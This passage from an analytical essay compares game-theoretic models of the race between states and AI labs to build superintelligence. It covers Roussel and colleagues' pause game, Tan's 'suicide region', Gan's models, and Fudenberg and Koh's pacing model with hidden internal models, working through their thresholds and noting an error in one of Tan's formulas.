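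The formula for the chance of winning goes back to Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. It depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, so a side that makes no effort keeps some chance of success. Under the older formula, which uses the ratio of efforts, that side loses everything if its opponent makes any effort. Hirshleifer thought the difference formula suited wars in which the weaker side has refuges and the victor gets tired or distracted. For instance, a nation that surrenders may keep something because the victor cannot find and seize all the spoils. It is harder to see why a state that stops work on superintelligence would keep an 18% chance of building it first.

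Other models give some support to the idea that one contestant's restraint can help. In Gan's model of competing AI labs, if one lab nearly stops its capability research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. In the equal race above, one state's pause achieves 18% of the reduction from a mutual pause when σ is 0.1, and 32% when σ is 0.2. But part of the benefit in Gan's model comes from the other labs, which respond by cutting the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%.

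The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same three ranges, but there the risk varies instead of the loss. If developers must stick to one choice throughout, only unsafe development is stable up to a maximum risk of about 51%, both outcomes are stable from there to 92%, and only safe development is stable above that. The ranges arise for a different reason, though. In that game, an unsafe rival's disaster doesn't affect a safe developer's payoff, so a developer can escape the danger by being careful.

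### When one state is ahead

A lead separates the two states' thresholds. The frontrunner will probably win without racing, so it gains little from extra speed, while the laggard may have no other way to get a good chance. Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these are the values of C that produce each one:

| Lead (Δ) | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
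|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The loss C needed to make mutual pausing the only equilibrium is largest when the states are exactly equal. With a lead of 0.1 and a C of 5, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard would race if it expected the frontrunner to race, and this would remain true until C reached 13.4. But the laggard can work out that the frontrunner will pause, and its best response is to pause too.

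In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard takes advantage by racing. When the frontrunner's lead is 0.2, the laggard would win 12% of the time if both paused, but wins 38% of the time by racing alone. The frontrunner still prefers to pause because it remains the likely winner and its victory would be safe. The chance of catastrophe is 5.7%, compared with 15% if both raced.

Threatening to race wouldn't help the frontrunner here. The laggard knows that the frontrunner would rather pause even after seeing the laggard race, so it has no reason to believe the threat.

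### Is this a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues define a pause as a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible, but states that pause in their model still compete. A pause by both states therefore looks more like a race between careful developers than a ban. One of them still builds a safe superintelligence, and if the two are equal, each has a 50% chance of building it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes something much closer to a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek needed for its R1 model. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, and might keep these rules for decades. No state that complied could win the race while the agreement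 lasted.

The difference changes both thresholds. Suppose a state that halts cannot win and both states get 0 if both halt. The prize is still 1, a rival's safe victory is still worth 0, and the risk from racing is still 15%. A state that races alone now expects 0.85 − 0.15C, so a mutual halt is stable only when C is at least 5.7, up from 1.6. Against a racer, halting yields −0.15C and racing yields 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing is better by 0.425 whatever C is, so the second threshold disappears.

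*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a game of this kind. If one state races, even certain doom would only make the other indifferent between racing and pausing. The essay points out that mutual pausing could become the only equilibrium if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives a simple example of this. Two parties each decide whether to start an AI that designs its own successors. Starting one gives that party a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to each party. If the damage from two projects adds up, neither party should start one when r is above 1, whatever the other does. If a second project adds no damage, r cancels out of a party's decision when the other party starts one, just as C does in the halt above.

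Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between these extremes. If a second project added a fifth as much damage as the first, for example, restraint would be the better response to a racer once r passed 5. A finite loss can therefore make a true halt the only equilibrium, but only if a second racer adds to the danger. A halted state's chance of winning cannot produce this result.

### The fixed 15%

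One of the surveys behind the 15% is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Its median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, while the averages ranged from about 14% to 21%. Those questions asked about the overall effect of future AI, so respondents may already have allowed for the precautions they expect developers to take. We therefore can't tell from their answers how much riskier racing is than pausing.

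Changing the 15% has a surprising effect because the same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. The middle column below changes both the risk and the speed advantage, while the last column changes only the risk. In each pair, the first number is the C at which mutual pausing becomes stable, and the second is the C at which it becomes the only stable outcome.

| Risk from racing | Speed advantage changes with the risk | Speed advantage stays the same |
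|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

If racing is more dangerous but no faster, both thresholds fall. If it is more dangerous because it is faster, mutual pausing becomes stable at a smaller loss, but a much larger loss is needed to rule out mutual racing. The cutoff of 8.9 therefore depends on how much safety is lost for a given gain in speed, which nobody has measured.

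### A middle option

Roussel and colleagues let states choose only between full safety and a 15% risk, reasoning that governments make coarse decisions. They suggest that a third choice, continuing development with more attention to safety, might be rational in a narrow "Goldilocks zone".

If states can choose any level of safety between 0.85 and 1, there is a zone of partial precaution. Two equal states then choose the level of safety that Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives for teams that know they are evenly matched, which is 2σ(1 + C) when W is 1. When σ is 0.1, both states take the least precaution if C is below 3.25, partial precaution if C is between 3.25 and 4, and full precaution if C is above 4.

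As in Armstrong and colleagues' race with a survival floor, racing and pausing are never both stable when states can choose any safety level. At a C of 5, a state facing a racer would lower its expected payoff from −0.33 to −0.43 if it jumped to full safety. But raising its safety level from 0.85 to 0.88 would increase its payoff to −0.31. Its rival would then have a reason to become more careful too, and mutual racing would not last.

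Small cuts in precaution can also undermine a pause. At a C of 3, a state whose rival takes full precaution loses by racing outright but gains slightly by lowering its own safety level to 0.975. Full precaution is therefore stable only once C reaches 4, compared with 1.6 in the two-choice version. From 4 upward it is also the only equilibrium, which in the two-choice version requires a C of 8.9.

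### A single decision

Each state chooses only once, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They expect states in a longer race to pause until a little more safety is worth less than getting ahead of the rival. Seeing one state pause may also lead others to stop, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Timing can make one state's restraint much more valuable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leader six months ahead of a racing follower. The leader can halt for 12 months before the follower catches up, because most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. If the leader uses the 12 months for safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both pause, it falls to 27%, so in this illustration the leader's restraint alone achieves nearly all of the benefit.

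The result assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both countries continue until they finish, even a mutual pause of 24 months leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% under that assumption. The leader may also have less time than Gan assumes. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

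Once states can respond to each other, a greater fear of catastrophe may at first make an agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's game, a state that catches its rival secretly advancing can restart its own programme, and this threat deters cheating. But restarting makes a catastrophe more likely, so a state that values survival enough would rather stay paused. In the paper's example, each state values its survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4. If survival were worth between 3 and 8, a state would stay paused against a cheating rival but would cheat against one it expected to stay paused. If survival were worth more than 8, it would pause in both cases.

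## Tan's deployment race: a shared loss that has no effect on the decision

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, so a large enough loss gives it a reason to pause even when its rival is racing. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) describes a race in which holding back does not prevent the loss, so the size of the loss has no effect on when the players act. Tan kept this result when revising the paper in May 2026.

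Tan starts from a puzzle in finance. A company that can choose when to make an irreversible investment has a real option. When the outcome is very uncertain, the company usually does better to wait and learn more, and even rivals in a winner-takes-all patent race may hold off for this reason. Yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AGI, which is uncertain and dangerous.

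### Leader and follower

Two players each choose when to deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader, the other is the follower, and the game ends there. The AGI is worth v, which moves at random around a trend, and the leader pays a cost I that it cannot recover. With probability π the AGI is safe, in which case the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise both suffer the shared loss D. The expected payoffs are

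leader: (1 − S)πv − (1 − π)D − I

follower: Sπv − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first removes it and leaves (1 − 2S)πv − I, which is how much better it is to lead than to follow. As long as S is below one half, leading is better once v exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)π).

This is the trigger, the value at which the players rush to deploy. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires v to exceed

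(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Suppose that I is 10, S is 0 and π is 0.8.

| D | Trigger | Worthwhile value | Leader's payoff at v = 30 | Follower's payoff at v = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 14 | 0 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | −6 | −20 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | −186 | −200 |

Tan calls the range between the trigger and the worthwhile value the "suicide region". A player in this region deploys at an expected loss because it would lose 14 more by letting its rival go first. This difference is the same in every row.

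The rush to deploy can also eliminate the whole benefit of winning. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that when two firms compete to adopt first, the threat of being beaten leaves them with equal payoffs. If Tan's players deploy as soon as v reaches 12.5, the leader pays 10 for an asset worth 10 on average. With D at 100, the leader and follower both have an expected payoff of −20.

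Tan's revised paper adds a comparison with a planner who cares about both players. The planner counts the loss twice, so it would wait until v reached 62.5 when D is 100, or 512.5 when D is 1,000. A larger loss therefore widens the gap between what the players do and what would be best for them jointly.

Neither the trigger nor the worthwhile value depends on how uncertain v is. The worthwhile value is a break-even point, and a developer with no rival would usually wait for a higher value, because deploying at break-even gives up the chance to learn more. The gap between 12.5 and 37.5 therefore understates how much competition brings deployment forward.

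Safety does affect the trigger. In Tan's model, π = 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.2 a year, π is 18% after one year and the trigger is 55. After eight years, π is 80% and the trigger is 12.5. So even a racer holds back a very unsafe AGI at first, but only because it would probably not recover its costs. If the cost I were zero, the trigger would be zero at any level of safety.

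### When the loss-making range exists

The range exists whenever the trigger is below the worthwhile value. Comparing the two formulas gives the condition

D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) derives the same condition. If the winner takes everything, S is 0 and any positive loss is enough, unless the AGI is certain to be safe.

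Tan's paper gives a different condition, D > (πv(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π). Because it contains v, we can use it only to check whether a particular asset value falls in the range, not whether the range exists. It is also correct only when S is 0, because the leader keeps a share of 1 − S, not 1 − 2S.

With S at 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, the range exists once D passes about 17, and an asset worth 30 falls inside it once D passes 46. Under the printed condition, the threshold for that asset would be 22, so at a D of 30 deployment would count as loss-making even though the leader expects to gain 3.2. The error doesn't affect the cancellation or the winner-takes-all case that Tan mainly discusses.

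Tan also lists as a limitation the assumption that both players suffer the same loss, D. Unequal losses would not change the trigger, because each player compares its own payoff from leading with its own payoff from following, and its loss is the same in both cases.

### Thinking oneself safer

The loss returns if a player thinks that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75. Letting the rival go first now adds five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to hurry. With S at 0, the trigger becomes

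(I − D × believed safety advantage)/π.

At a D of 100, the trigger falls from 12.5 to 6.25. At a D of 200 it reaches zero, and beyond that the player would deploy a worthless AGI just to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. At a D of 1,000, the player only has to believe it has an advantage of one percentage point for the trigger to fall to zero.

Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, and sees the same reasoning in Elon Musk's decision to found xAI as a corrective to rivals he considered misaligned, and in Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

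If each player thinks it is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, and the people most worried about catastrophe may race hardest. But this effect depends on the disagreement. If both agreed on which player was safer, a larger loss would make that player deploy sooner and the other wait longer. In the example, the less safe player's trigger would be 20 at a D of 100 and 80 at a D of 1,000.

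Tan argues that a warning shot, meaning a limited disaster such as a financial crash caused by an AI trading program, would only raise developers' estimate of D. That would either change nothing or, if each developer thinks itself safer than its rivals, speed up the race. Tan therefore disagrees with the many people who expect a warning shot to frighten developers into cooperating.

That reply leaves out what developers might learn about π. If both players concluded from a disaster that their systems had a 50% chance of being safe instead of 80%, the trigger would rise from 12.5 to 20. The worthwhile value would rise much more, from 37.5 to 120 at a D of 100.

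### What happens if a player holds back?

The shared loss cancels out because the follower's payoff is based on the assumption that the rival deploys immediately, with the same chance of catastrophe. But holding back might lead the rival to take longer or not to deploy at all.

Let h be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if a player holds back. With S at 0, the trigger is

(I + (h − π)D)/π.

D drops out only if h equals π. The table keeps I at 10 and π at 0.8.

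| If the player holds back | h | Trigger at D = 100 | Trigger at D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less careful rival deploys | 0.75 | 6.25 | Any value |
| An equally careful rival deploys now | 0.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The rival takes a little more care | 0.82 | 15 | 37.5 |
| The rival takes much more care | 0.9 | 25 | 137.5 |
| Nobody deploys | 1 | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The second row shows Tan's trigger, and the last row shows the worthwhile value. If D is 1,000, even a two-point improvement in safety triples the trigger, so the result is fragile when the loss is large.

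Whether a player should hold back depends on how likely its rival is to do the same. Suppose the players choose only once, with v at 30 and D at 100. A player that deploys alone gets −6 and leaves its rival with −20. If both try to deploy, each has an equal chance of being first and expects −13. If neither does, both get 0. This is a stag hunt, in which a player should hold back if it is at least 54% sure that its rival will. When D is 1,000, it needs to be only 4% sure.

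Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In a stag hunt, though, a pause can work by changing what each player expects the other to do.

Waiting is harder to sustain when players can deploy at any moment. When D is 100, deployment becomes worthwhile once v reaches 37.5, so each player expects a rush at that point. If v is 37, deploying has an expected payoff of −0.4, while a player who waits risks coming second and getting −20. Both would therefore rush at 37. But then each would want to deploy slightly earlier, and the same reasoning moves the rush back towards a v of 12.5. Nobody can punish the first player to deploy, because deployment ends the game.

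This argument supports Tan's trigger, but it needs a future date at which someone would want to deploy. Research on timing games explains why. In *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015), a rush begins when both players would rather lead and can expect no later outcome that is at least as good. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) similarly finds that a rush is unavoidable when leading is worth more than the most that players could expect from waiting.

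Tan places no upper limit on v, so deployment might always become worthwhile one day. Suppose instead that the AGI could never be worth more than 200 and that π stayed at 0.8. If D were above 750, deployment would never be worthwhile, and both players could wait indefinitely. Rushing would also remain an equilibrium, but the size of the loss would determine whether it was the only one.

Progress on safety could remove that alternative. If D were 1,000 and an AGI worth 200 became 85% safe, deploying it would have an expected payoff of 10. Players who foresaw this would have a reason to rush beforehand, while the AGI was less safe.

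### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Tan uses the model to argue that deterrence worked in the Cold War but will fail for AGI. In the nuclear version, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. A state that doesn't strike survives and gets 0, so striking is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

This threshold rises with D, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Tan argues that AGI has no such deterrent, because a leader whose deployment succeeded would dominate its rival too completely to fear retaliation, and one whose deployment failed would destroy both.

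But the nuclear formula is the same as the formula for the worthwhile value of AGI when S is 0, and with the same numbers it also gives 37.5 and 262.5. The two cases differ because Tan assumes that if a state waits, a nuclear rival stays peaceful but an AGI rival deploys, so reversing those assumptions would reverse the conclusion.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats both contests as stag hunts. In its nuclear example, two states that refrain from striking get 0 each, and a state that strikes a peaceful rival gets −2 because the rival retaliates. But if the rival is going to strike, a state gets −4 by striking and −5 by refraining, because a first strike destroys some of the rival's weapons. Fear of attack can therefore undermine nuclear restraint too.

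*Nuclear fallacy*, Tan's January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, argues that states will race because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The formal model doesn't depend on this claim, since its players race even though a safe defeat is worth 0 to them. If defeat were worth −5 instead, the trigger would fall from 12.5 to 7.5. Unlike fear of a shared catastrophe, fear of losing to a rival can therefore change the decision.

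### Why the models disagree

Abraham and colleagues find that mutual care becomes stable when the cost of acceleration is high enough. In Tan's model, a shared loss creates no such threshold, because it falls on the leader and the follower alike. The two models give the same result when the rival is certain to race, because the cost cancels out in Abraham and colleagues' game too. They differ because Abraham and colleagues also consider a careful rival, against whom a country can avoid the cost altogether by staying careful.

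The disagreement comes down to whether a contestant is pivotal, meaning that its own restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe. Restraint has a price, because it reduces what a contestant can expect from outcomes without a catastrophe. It is worthwhile when D is at least

the expected value given up ÷ the reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

The table applies this to examples from all three models. The prize is 100 in Abraham and colleagues' game and in Roussel and colleagues' game, and v is 30 in Tan's.

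| Model | What the rival does | Value given up | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | D needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Deploys if the player holds back | 14 | 0 | No loss is enough |
| Tan, with a rival that also waits | Waits | 14 | 20 points | 70 |
| Abraham and colleagues, with a 10% risk | Stays careful | 8.4 | 10 points | 84 |
| Abraham and colleagues, with a 10% risk | Accelerates | 14.4 | 0 | No loss is enough |
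| Roussel and colleagues, with equal states and σ = 0.1 | Pauses | 19.5 | 12.3 points | 160 |
| Roussel and colleagues, with equal states and σ = 0.1 | Races | 24.3 | 2.7 points | 890 |

Restraint means giving up a similar amount in most of these rows. The required loss varies so much because the reduction in risk varies, and when that reduction is zero, no loss is large enough. The reduction is never zero in Roussel and colleagues' model, because a pausing state sometimes wins.

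Gan's competing AI labs are partly pivotal, because each controls only its own share of the danger. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability research immediately. One lab's research would then advance every lab's technology, so each lab would bear all the danger that its own work created. No lab could get ahead either, and Gan finds that the labs would slow to the pace that was best for them jointly. Real releases fall short of this ideal, because labs publish late, keep some work private and cannot stop foreign rivals from using the results.

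In Gan's model, making labs more pivotal solves only part of the problem. When racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, ending the contest for the prize would remove over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the joint pace, even if each lab still counted only its own share of the danger. When racing carries a 25% chance, it would remove 69%. Ending the contest removes less of the difference if the labs already count the full danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in the first case and 44% in the second.

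Tan's assumption fits best near the end of a close race, when a rival has an equally dangerous system ready to deploy, and less well when the rival is years behind. Tan accepts this and argues that reliable monitoring could restore caution by showing the leader that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. In the example with D at 100, the leader could then wait for a value of at least 37.5 instead of rushing at 12.5. Tan's other remedies are to make the deployer bear a private loss or share the prize. Kapelko proposes a matchmaker that would arrange cooperation between labs and charge fees to fund safety research.

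Monitoring could also backfire late in the race. A player that learned its rival was about to deploy might release its own unfinished system first. The two players would then again be choosing between leading and following, and D would cancel out.

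## Fudenberg and Koh's model: restraint over time

Tan's race ends at the first deployment, so neither player can respond to the other's move. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two firms that develop AI continuously until there is a disaster. Each firm can see the other's progress and can speed up or slow down at any moment. Whether a firm benefits from restraint therefore depends on how its rival will respond, as well as on the danger.

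### Outrunning safety

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (standing still) to 1 (the maximum). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh measure safety knowledge on the same scale as capability, so a firm with a capability of 3 is safe once safety knowledge reaches 3.

There is no risk of disaster until the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. After that, a disaster can happen at any time, and the disaster rate (the chance of a disaster per unit of time) never falls as the gap widens. The follower's capability has no effect on the risk. If the leader slows down, safety can catch up, which ends the danger.

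A firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

A firm that develops at full speed adds α to the growth rate of its own profit and subtracts β from the growth rate of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when both race, at rate α − β. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when both firms move at speed g and stay level with safety. Under pacing, profits grow at the slower rate g(α − β) and there is no risk.

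A disaster costs the firms only their future profits, so the loss grows with the prize and there is no separate D to vary. The disaster rate plays the role that D plays in other models.

### Two cutoffs

During a race, the disaster rate usually rises as safety falls behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this changing rate in a single number, the effective disaster rate, λ. It is the constant rate that would make permanent racing worth the same to a firm as the changing rate does. It is also a weighted average of the rates firms would face during the race. Earlier rates get more weight because firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them.

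If r is the rate at which firms discount the future, then for every 1 of current profit, the two outcomes are worth

mutual racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

mutual pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that each firm gives up when both slow down.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its own slower progress costs it (1 − g)α in growth, and its rival goes on eroding its profit as fast as before. A firm that is ahead will slow down against a rival that never does only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α. The two comparisons produce three ranges:

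- **λ below (1 − g)(α − β):** only racing is stable.
- **λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** racing and pacing are both stable.
- **λ above (1 − g)α:** pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it exists only because a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit. If β were zero, the two cutoffs would be the same and firms would have no coordination problem. When both firms slow down, each gets back (1 − g)β of the growth it gave up, because its rival erodes its profit more slowly. A firm that slows down alone gets nothing back. The middle range is therefore a stag hunt like the one in Abraham and colleagues' one-shot game, but here a high enough danger can end the stag hunt.

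Making the firms bear some of society's loss would lower the cutoffs, and the effect is simple to calculate if the disaster rate is constant above safety. Suppose that a disaster also costs each firm m times what its future would have been worth under mutual pacing. The lower cutoff then becomes

(1 − g)(α − β)/(1 + m).

An extra loss equal to the value of that future halves the disaster rate at which pacing becomes possible, and a loss nine times that value cuts the rate to a tenth of its original level.

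### A worked example

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate rises by about 6.4 for each unit by which the leader is ahead of safety, so the effective rate is 0.9. The next table adds a lower and a higher effective rate. Each value is per unit of current profit, and the fourth column shows the value of slowing down alone for a firm so far ahead that its rival would never catch up.

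| Effective disaster rate | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.4 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | 0.333 | Both |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | 0.333 | Pacing |

At 0.9, pacing is worth 16% more to each firm than racing, even though it halves the growth of their profits. But a firm can't get that benefit by slowing down on its own. Suppose firm A is level with safety at a capability of 0.20, and firm B is behind at 0.10. If A slows to speed 0.5 while B develops at full speed, B catches up after 0.2 units of time. If B then keeps racing, A must race too, having lost its lead after a short period of safety.

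This plan is worth 0.3396 to A, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so A rejects it. Changing the length of the slowdown wouldn't help, because the plan's value is always a weighted average of 0.333, the value of pacing alone, and 0.345, the value of racing. If B responded by pacing once it had caught up, the same slowdown would be worth 0.370 to A, and A would choose it.

When the effective rate is 1.2, A gains from slowing down even if it is certain that B never will. Slowing down is then worth 0.322 to A, compared with 0.313 for racing.

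With a constant disaster rate, an extra loss nine times as large as the value of the paced future would lower the two cutoffs in this example from 0.5 to 0.05 and from 1 to about 0.085.

### Who is pivotal?

A is pivotal in this example because it is ahead. But if two firms are exactly level and one slows down while the other races, the leading edge of the technology still moves at full speed. The risk is unchanged, and the firm that slowed down only loses profit. The same problem removes D from the decision in Tan's model.

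The upper cutoff depends on how strictly we define an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh's three ranges are for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm chooses its speed based only on the current position (the two capabilities and the state of safety). Its choice must be the best one from every possible position, including those the firms never reach. Above the upper cutoff, permanent racing doesn't meet this requirement because a firm that found itself ahead would slow down. An ordinary Nash equilibrium only requires the firms' choices to be best along the path they actually follow. If two level firms expect each other to race forever, permanent racing is therefore a Nash equilibrium however high the disaster rate is.

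The outcome also depends on where the firms start. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. Firms that are level with each other and slightly ahead of safety pause until safety catches up. If they are too far ahead of safety, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting. In the worked example, this happens once they are about 0.65 ahead. Even when the effective rate is above the upper cutoff, a leader that starts ahead of safety may race for a while before it pauses.

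### Patience and safety research

More patient firms are more likely to pace. The cutoffs don't depend on r, but the effective disaster rate does, because patient firms give more weight to the later and more dangerous stages of a race. These are the results if only r changes in the example:

| Discount rate, r | Effective disaster rate | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Both |
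| 6 | 0.53 | Both |
| 10 | 0.33 | Racing |

The same technology can therefore produce any of the three results, depending on how far ahead the firms look. If the disaster rate were constant beyond safety, patience would not change these ranges, because the later stages of a race would be no more dangerous than the early ones.

Faster safety research also favours pacing, even though it makes racing less dangerous. The effective disaster rate falls because racing firms get ahead of safety more slowly, but both cutoffs fall too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the cutoffs fall at least as much in proportion, provided that each further step beyond safety adds no more danger than the last.

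| Speed of safety research, g | Effective disaster rate | Cutoffs | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 0.8 and 1.6 | Both |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.5 and 1 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Pacing |

Safety research cannot always have this large an effect. If the disaster rate in the example rose by less than 4 per unit instead of 6.4, racing would remain stable at every value of g below 1. If it rose by less than 2, racing would be the only stable outcome.

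### Hidden internal models

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models in secret and deploy them after a fixed delay, L. A rival learns about a model only when the firm deploys it, and both profits and risk depend on deployed models.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one starts to race. Its rival notices after L units of time and starts racing too. By then the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for the rest of the race. A longer delay increases this lead and so makes cheating more attractive.

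Below the lower cutoff, pacing is unstable even with a very short delay. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable with any delay, because the danger alone is enough to deter a firm from racing. Between the cutoffs, pacing is stable only up to some maximum delay. Fudenberg and Koh prove this last result for cases where the disaster rate, not just its average, always stays below the upper cutoff. Their proof does not cover the worked example, because the disaster rate there rises without limit, but we can keep the other numbers and make the rate constant beyond safety.

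| Constant disaster rate | Longest delay that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At a rate of 0.9 and a delay of 0.61, the cheating firm gains a lead of about 0.30, which makes its profit 36% higher than with a level rival. This gain just offsets the danger of the race that follows. A greater danger therefore allows pacing with poorer monitoring, much as a larger loss reduces the trust required in a one-shot stag hunt. But when the rate is only slightly above 0.5, even a short delay prevents pacing.

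These units of time don't correspond to months or years, so we can't use the table to judge whether actual delays are too long. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Such a delay matters more when development is fast, because a firm that is advancing quickly can build a large lead in six weeks.

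Assuming a fixed delay may also be too simple. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes employees' worries about models that their companies might never be able to release. A rival that waited for deployment would never learn about such a model. In Fudenberg and Koh's version with delays, an undeployed model does no harm, but Maheshwari and colleagues warn that internal use also creates risks. A secret race could then cause a disaster before either firm could respond.

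Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators, such as METR's, working inside the company. Other proposals would also shorten the period of secrecy. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want independent auditors to verify how companies divide their computing power between research and other uses. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring a company to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one.

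### When news of a stop travels slowly

In *Racing to Ruin*, where firms can only stop for good, Fudenberg and Koh examine a different kind of delay, in which a firm takes a random length of time to learn that its rival has stopped. Until it learns this and stops too, its technology keeps improving while its rival's stands still, and the danger continues.

If the news is slow enough, neither firm will stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. For example, when r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and the disaster rate is 1, racing forever is an equilibrium if news takes more than 15 units of time on average. With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. This limit is surprisingly long, because a disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average and the news would probably come too late. A firm is still willing to stop first and take that chance because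 a safe future is worth 8.5 times as much to it as racing. If the disaster rate were 2, the limit would rise to 35.

This assumes that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of 2, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

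- **Below about 9%**, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- **Between about 9% and 17%**, there is also an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once.
- **Above about 17%**, a rational firm is willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises.

The levels of trust are low because a disaster is so likely. A less dangerous technology would require more.

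Faster news can also make restraint harder. If firms plan to stop at the same time, each may be tempted to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. A firm stays in danger while it waits for this news, so faster news makes waiting less risky and the temptation stronger.

Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is more than about 2.3, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3, firms wait for confirmation and nobody stops. Below 0.6, news travels fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even when a large one would help.

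### When firms remember the past

The three ranges in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* come from strategies that depend only on the current position. Fudenberg and Koh show that the results change in some cases if firms can remember everything that has happened and reward or punish a rival for its past actions.

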